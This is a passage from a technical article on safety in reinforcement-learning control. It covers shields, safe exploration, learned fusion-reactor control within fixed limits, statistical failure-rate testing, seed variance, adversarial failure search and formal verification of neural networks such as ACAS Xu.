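| RECREG, model-free | 0.91 | 89.4% |
| RECREG, model-based | 0.06 | 98.4% |
| RECREG, exact | 0.99 | 99.7% |

The exact version gave up almost no reward for safety. Without exact knowledge of which actions were dangerous, RECREG either allowed too many collisions or almost stopped collecting food. In this task, much of the reward lost to safety was due to this missing knowledge.

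Goodall and Belardinelli also combined RECREG with DreamerV3, a method that trains policies inside a learned model of the environment. The theoretical guarantees then depend on that model being accurate enough. On three robot navigation tasks, violations fell by 89 to 96% compared with ordinary DreamerV3, but rewards fell by 22 to 62%. Results were better on the Atari game *Seaquest*, where violations under the diver rule fell by 86% and the average score was slightly higher. Checking each action roughly halved training speed.

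### When shaping destabilized the backup policy

Goodall and Belardinelli also tested whether potential-based shaping would help RECREG learn a rule with several stages. In a grid world, an agent that entered a certain kind of cell had to stay there for one more step. The first form of shaping automatically assigned a higher potential to stages of the rule closer to a violation, which penalized the agent for approaching one. This shaping slightly destabilized learning, and the model-free version of RECREG ended with a worse result.

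The same shaping had a stronger effect on Q-learning with a fixed penalty, causing it to collapse to a safe policy that earned no reward. A second form of shaping, which based the potential on how many stages the agent was from returning to the start of the rule, improved both methods. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that small changes to costs can upset the balance between safety and reward in methods that combine the two.

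The results come from one task, but they support Bahrpeyma's distinction between preserving the best policy and keeping training stable. A mismatch in discounting may also have contributed to them, because the potentials cancel only if shaping uses the same discount factor as the costs. The published shaping formula includes γ, while the backup policy's costs are undiscounted before a violation.

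### Stability guarantees from a small safe region

An older approach starts with a controller that is safe in a small region and gradually expands that region. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) does this with a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the desired state and positive elsewhere, like the energy of a pendulum. If every step lowers the function throughout the region where it is below a chosen value, the system stays in that region and eventually returns to the desired state.

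"Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees" (2017) describes a program that learns a statistical model of a system, with a margin of error for each prediction. The program tries a new action only if even the worst prediction within that margin keeps the system in the safe region. Each measurement reduces the model's uncertainty, which could allow a larger safe region and a better policy. In a simulation, the program improved a neural-network controller that balanced a pendulum upright, without ever letting the pendulum fall. The safe region had grown considerably after 50 measurements.

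The guarantee requires a safe starting controller, reliable margins of error and a system without sudden jumps in behaviour. It also holds only with high probability, and the experiment used narrower margins than the theory requires so that learning would be faster. The method is also hard to scale because the program checks a grid of states. With 100 values per measurement, a pendulum's angle and speed give 10,000 grid points, while a machine with six measurements would have a trillion.

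### Learned control in a fusion experiment

The DIII-D research reactor in San Diego is a real example of learned control within fixed limits. It is a tokamak, a machine that uses magnetic fields to hold an extremely hot gas called plasma. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes PACMAN, a software framework that connects learned models to the machine's controls. PACMAN typically completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds, while a focused human operator needs seconds to respond (Hale, 2026, *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*).

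In one experiment, a reinforcement-learning controller trained in a simulator set the power of the heating systems to follow a target plasma pressure and create regions in the plasma that hold heat well. PACMAN first checked the sensor data for errors. The learned policy then requested heating power, and a final stage limited each command to a fixed range before passing it on. Other parts of the control system had their own limits.

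These limits apply to single commands, so they are much simpler than a shield that works backward from failures. They can block an excessive request to a heating system, but a series of permitted requests could still make the plasma unstable. PACMAN is also too slow for some instabilities that develop in less than a millisecond.

If an essential measurement is missing, the affected controller issues no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands, PACMAN forwards neither. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action and suggest adding a planned shutdown sequence as an alternative.

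### When a planner is the better choice

A shield usually reduces performance somewhat because it has to allow for uncertainty. Suppose a reactor's temperature reading can be wrong by 2 degrees and the temperature can rise by 3 degrees before a command takes effect. The shield must intervene 5 degrees below the true limit, even if most of those interventions are unnecessary. Better sensors or a more accurate model would let the reactor run closer to its limit, but training the DQN further would not.

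If engineers have a model accurate enough to predict both danger and performance, they may not need a learned policy. A planner can search for the best actions within the limits, and when a limit changes, engineers can enter the new value without retraining a network. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) shows that a planner can also learn its model from data. Each of its plans must end in a region where a safe controller can take over, so with high probability a safe action is always available.

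Learned policies are often recommended for their speed, which matters more in some plants than in others. In the DIII-D experiments, the reinforcement-learning controller took 0.8 milliseconds to compute a decision, and a planner for the plasma's density and rotation took 15 milliseconds. Both were fast enough for their tasks. For a pump with hourly decisions, the difference would not matter.

A learned policy is easier to justify when performance is hard to model but danger is simple to define. A warehouse robot might have to choose among thousands of routes through unpredictable traffic, while its main safety rule depends only on its speed, braking distance and distance to the nearest obstacle. A DQN could choose the route and a conventional controller could apply the brakes. If engineers can measure a machine's condition directly and understand how it wears, a simple maintenance threshold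 may be enough without a learned policy.

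## Testing whether a policy is safe enough

A shield enforces only the rules that engineers wrote down, and the model behind it may be wrong. Engineers therefore need to know how often the whole system fails before they put a controller into service. They can learn little about this from an average score. Suppose a pump controller earns 100 units in every run except one in 10,000, when it wrecks the pump and loses 100,000. Its true average is about 90. A test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of including no wrecks and giving an average of exactly 100. A single wreck lowers the average to about 0, so no test of this size gives a result near 90.

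### Three million clean trials

Counting failures gives a clearer answer. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If exactly one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the test needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

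*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million accident-free miles. The paper points out that the company would have to test-drive at least 100 million miles. That distance is too short to show with 95% confidence that the car has less than one accident per 100 million miles, because a car with exactly that rate has a 37% chance of covering the distance without an accident. The company would need about 300 million accident-free miles.

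The rule assumes independent trials under the conditions of actual use. On one pump, 3 million hours would take 342 years. A thousand pumps would log them in about four months, but consecutive hours on the same pump are not independent trials if a fault takes 500 hours to develop. Simulated trials are faster, but they only put an upper bound on the failure rate in the simulator.

The result also applies only to the policy that engineers tested. Retraining changes the network's weights and can change its choice in any state, so the count goes back to zero. Testing many policies also makes the test weaker. If engineers test 20 policies whose failure rates are exactly at the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck. They would have to test any policy that passed again on fresh trials.

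Replaying old failures after retraining is a useful check, but an agent can learn to handle those cases and still fail in others. Uesato and colleagues replayed the starting positions from which a simulated humanoid had fallen during training. In one case, the trained agent didn't fall from any of them but still fell from other positions.

### Variation between training runs

Engineers can estimate how much a retrained policy might differ from the old one by training many policies with different random seeds. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the random actions during exploration. Henderson and colleagues drew attention to the seed's effect on results in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), they ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average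 learning curves could look as if they came from different algorithms. None of the papers the team reviewed had used more than five seeds.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) proposed reporting the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, together with a confidence interval. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, several well-known improvements on the 100,000-step Atari benchmark vanished or reversed when Agarwal and colleagues took statistical uncertainty into account. The interquartile mean makes comparisons between algorithms more reliable, but it discards the worst runs, which matter most for safety. An algorithm that produced a dangerous policy in 24 of 100 runs could get the same score as one that never did.

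*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) reports that many studies still give only the uncertainty in an average. A confidence interval around that average shrinks as researchers add runs, even if the runs differ as much as before. Tanaka and Mahmood measured how much runs differ by training DQN and its descendant Rainbow 100 times each on five Atari games. The table shows scores near the end of training, averaged over the games, on a scale from 0 to 100.

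| Method | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 8 | 21 | 32 |
| Rainbow | 61 | 72 | 82 |

Rainbow scored much higher than DQN, but the gap between its good and bad runs was nearly as wide. In comparable tests of supervised learning, the gap was at most 5 points. Standard deviations can also fail to show bad runs. On a pendulum task, about 30% of PPO runs failed, and they fell outside a band of one standard deviation around the mean.

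The number of runs in recent studies still varies widely. The bearing study used three per setting, Park and colleagues used four, and the cyber-defence study used 25. The calculation behind the 3/n rule also applies to training runs, although small numbers of runs need the exact formula. If three out of three runs produce a good policy, the training method could still produce a bad one up to 63% of the time. With 25 good runs the limit is 11%, and with 100 it is 3%.

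### When every run agrees

Close agreement between seeds can also mislead, because changing the seed doesn't correct a flaw that all the runs share. In the bearing study, the DQN runs agreed for most penalty values because they shared a cost formula that favoured letting every bearing fail. Runs can also share an exploration method that never reaches the reward, or a simulator that leaves out a hazard.

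When Tanaka and Mahmood compared four algorithms on 48 simulated control tasks, failed runs often had similarly low scores, which made an unsuccessful algorithm look consistent. They therefore left 27 tasks out of their main comparison of variation. On each of those tasks, the 95th-percentile run of at least one algorithm scored below 200 out of 1,000. A different kind of solution can reveal a shared failure, as the planner did in the bearing study by keeping every bearing running.

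### Choosing a checkpoint

Performance also rises and falls within a single run. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each, and measured the average return of the successive policies from 500 starting states. They calculated how far each policy had fallen from the best one so far:

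(best − current) / (best − min{current, average so far})

The measure is 0 for a new best policy and 1 for any policy at or below the average so far. Its median ranged from 0.02 on a lunar-lander task to 0.44 on a two-legged walking task. Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend using separate test episodes to choose a policy instead of keeping the last one. Their version used five episodes per test and lengthened training by about a fifth.

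Such tests can identify policies with a high average return, but five episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Even much longer tests may not distinguish between candidate policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 checkpoints from one run that trained a simulated humanoid to stand. After extensive random testing, 36 of them had never failed, so there was no basis for choosing among them. Using a search aimed at likely failures, the researchers selected a policy more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select.

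### Looking for failures deliberately

That search relies on the fact that agents fail more often early in training, and often in situations similar to those that defeat the finished agent. It works as follows:

1. During training, the program records each episode's starting conditions, the stage of training and whether the agent failed.
2. A second network learns to predict the probability of failure from these records.
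3. The program generates many possible starting conditions and picks the one with the highest predicted risk.
4. It runs the finished agent from there, and repeats the last two steps until the agent fails.

Uesato and colleagues compared this with random testing on five agents for each of two tasks. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure.

| Task | Random testing | Learned search |
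|---|---|---|
| Driving without hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Keeping a humanoid standing | 110,000 | 33 |

The humanoid agent had trained for about 300,000 episodes. At a rate of one failure in 110,000 episodes, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. On average, random testing took 77 hours to find a failure, while the search took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training the predictor.

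Tests chosen for their difficulty exaggerate the failure rate, so engineers have to give each failure less weight. Suppose 1% of starting positions are awkward, and the agent falls in one in 100 trials from those positions and never from the others. Its true failure rate is one in 10,000. If engineers test only awkward positions, they see a fall about once in 100 trials. Multiplying that rate by 0.01, the share of awkward positions, gives the correct rate.

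This example works only because the other positions are completely safe. The actual method therefore gives every position some chance of being selected. The method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, while random testing needed 510,000.

The search can miss a failure very unlike those of earlier versions. Finding no failures doesn't justify a 3/n limit, because the trials were not a random sample of normal operation.

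### Proving properties of a network

Verification programs can check every input in a given range, not just a sample. Their best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculated the value of each action by dynamic programming, which applies the Bellman equation to a known model. The resulting table was more than 2 gigabytes. According to *Reluplex* (2017), 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes could replace it.

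Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five instructions: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn. The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score. Unlike a DQN, these networks learned from a finished table, so they avoided most of the difficulties of trial-and-error learning. Proofs about them are therefore not evidence that a DQN would learn an equally good policy.

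The networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Suppose a turn beats "clear of conflict" by a margin of

m = 2 ReLU(x) − x + 0.5

for a sensor reading x between −1 and 1. Testing a million readings would leave gaps between them, but a proof needs only two cases. If x is positive or zero, m = x + 0.5. If x is negative, m = −x + 0.5. The margin is at least 0.5 in both, so the turn always wins.

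An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. The Reluplex program avoids most of them by working out which units can't switch within the range in question. After it had split about 10% of the units into cases, the rest were often already settled. It checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks proved | Refuted | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Clear" scores below a set limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 41 | 0 | 4 |
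| 2. "Clear" is never the worst option in similar conditions | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3. Never "clear" with an intruder directly ahead | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. A second version of property 3 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in a particular region | 1 each | 0 | 0 |
| 7. No strong turn at large vertical separation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Only "clear" or weak left after a weak left at large vertical separation | 0 | 1 | 0 |

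A refutation does not always indicate a fault in the network. The violations of property 2 were acceptable because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating their previous instruction. The counterexample to property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

Verification has become much faster since Reluplex spent about 110 hours on property 1 alone. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three programs settled all 186 combinations of property and network, including the five that Reluplex left unfinished. They proved 139 and refuted 47, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Engineers could therefore recheck the whole set within six hours of retraining a network, whereas they would have to run 3 million trials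 again from the start.

Larger networks remain harder to verify. On 60 questions about image classifiers, chosen to include many that an earlier attempt had failed to settle, the best program settled 63%. Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample, including the overall winner, which did so once. The organizers eventually want to require proofs that another program can check.

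A yes-or-no answer also doesn't distinguish a single bad input from a large region of them. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) instead calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network breaks a rule. Its bounds were tighter than an earlier method's, but they depend on an assumed distribution of inputs.

### One decision and a whole encounter

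The ten properties concern single instructions. A proof that the network orders a turn when an intruder is directly ahead does not show that this turn and the ones after it prevent a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole encounters under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, instant obedience to every instruction, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

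Their program works backward from the collision. It divides all positions within 500 feet of the intruder, with all permitted speeds and headings, into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft would have been one second earlier and keeps only the states in which the network would have given the necessary instruction. It repeats this until no states remain or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which an encounter begins. To make the calculation manageable, the program rounds the network's inputs to a grid. It then uses the original networks to replay any collision it finds.

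The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one collision, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Bak and Tran could prove safety only for versions with rounded inputs and restricted speeds. The proof took about 32 minutes when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and about a minute when each aircraft had a single fixed speed.

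They also simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. The batches averaged about 17 collisions with both aircraft at the same altitude and 0.07 with their altitudes converging, so about 93% of the converging-altitude batches would contain none. By the 3/n rule, a batch with no collisions would support the conclusion that the collision rate is below two in a million. That conclusion would be correct for randomly chosen encounters, but a flight route that regularly produced one of the dangerous patterns could have a much higher rate.

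Some newer checks cover every future step without following whole encounters. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a network marks states as safe, much like the safety values in reachability analysis. The verifier must show that every marked state obeys the safety rule and that the controller always moves from one marked state to another. If both hold, the system never leaves the safe set. Three programs settled all 12 test cases, proving six and refuting six. The tasks had only two to six state variables, and the proofs depend on the accuracy of the model of the system's motion.

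### Training a policy that is easier to verify

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make verification part of training. They use DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous actions. If a sensor may be wrong by up to ε, the program passes the entire range of possible readings through the network and calculates a set that contains every possible output. The loss for the value network is

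½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln D

where c is the centre of the output set, y the training target, D the width of the set, and η the weight on robustness. The first term makes the estimate accurate, and the second keeps it from varying much with sensor error. A similar penalty applies to the actions. Wendl and colleagues could verify the resulting agents for sensor errors up to nine times as large as with standard training.

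For a DQN, the corresponding proof must show that the chosen action keeps the highest Q-value for every reading within the sensor's error. If the Q-value of braking stays between 9.1 and 9.5 over that range and that of accelerating stays between 7.8 and 8.4, the agent will always brake. In the first state of the 300-step lock, the Q-values of the two actions differ by only 0.0005, so a tiny change in a reading could reverse the choice.
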